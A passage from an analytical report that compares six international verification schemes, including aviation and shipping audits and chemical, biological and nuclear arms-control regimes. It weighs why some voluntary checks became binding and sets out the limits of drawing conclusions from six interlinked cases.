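Most of these features do little to distinguish the schemes that became binding from those that stayed voluntary. Of the four schemes where a treaty already existed, two became binding. The most dramatic scandal and the worst accident both involved schemes that stayed voluntary. Rivals exchanged biological information for decades without agreeing on inspections. Aviation audits became compulsory before the public could read the results.

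A fixed date for making checks compulsory fits the outcomes better, but it may be a sign of success more than a cause. Aviation and shipping regulators set their dates when they had already decided to make the audits compulsory. A much better test would be a date that governments set at the start of a voluntary scheme, before they know whether they will like the result, but none of the six cases has one.

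The position of the most powerful states may matter more than any factor in the table. American pressure helped bring about mandatory aviation audits, and both superpowers came to support a chemical weapons treaty. The United States rejected the biological agreement and, with Russia, opposed the nuclear amendment. But this explanation nearly restates the outcome, because a treaty meant to bind powerful states needs their consent, and it does not explain why they agreed to some checks and refused others.

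### What the six cases cannot prove

The comparison was designed to include three schemes that became binding and three that did not, so the even split does not mean that a voluntary scheme has a 50% chance of becoming compulsory. To estimate that chance, researchers would need to follow all comparable schemes from the time they began, including those that ended without anyone documenting them.

Chance could also produce a convincing pattern. If a feature had nothing to do with the outcome and was equally likely to be present or absent in each case, it would still divide the three successes perfectly from the three failures, in one direction or the other, 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. With five such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 15%, and it rises further as more features are tried in search of a match.

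The six cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than six independent cases would. Many Western negotiators modelled the biological agreement on the chemical one, and Mahley thought this had hurt the talks. Shipping regulators had several years of compulsory aviation audits to learn from.

The comparison also cannot show what would have happened without the voluntary schemes. The documents make it doubtful that the biological exchange or the nuclear reviews caused the refusals, because governments gave other reasons and had often held the same views for years. But a minister who felt less urgency because a voluntary scheme existed would rarely say so in a speech, and might not notice it. The survey experiments on crowding out can detect such an effect, which diplomatic records usually do not show.

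Finally, whether a scheme counts as a failure depends on when it is judged. The shipping audits would have counted as one in 2008, when they were still voluntary. The biological talks could yet lead to binding verification, although few delegates expect that soon. The three successful schemes took between four and ten years to become binding. The Network is two years old, so the lack of a treaty is still weak evidence either way.
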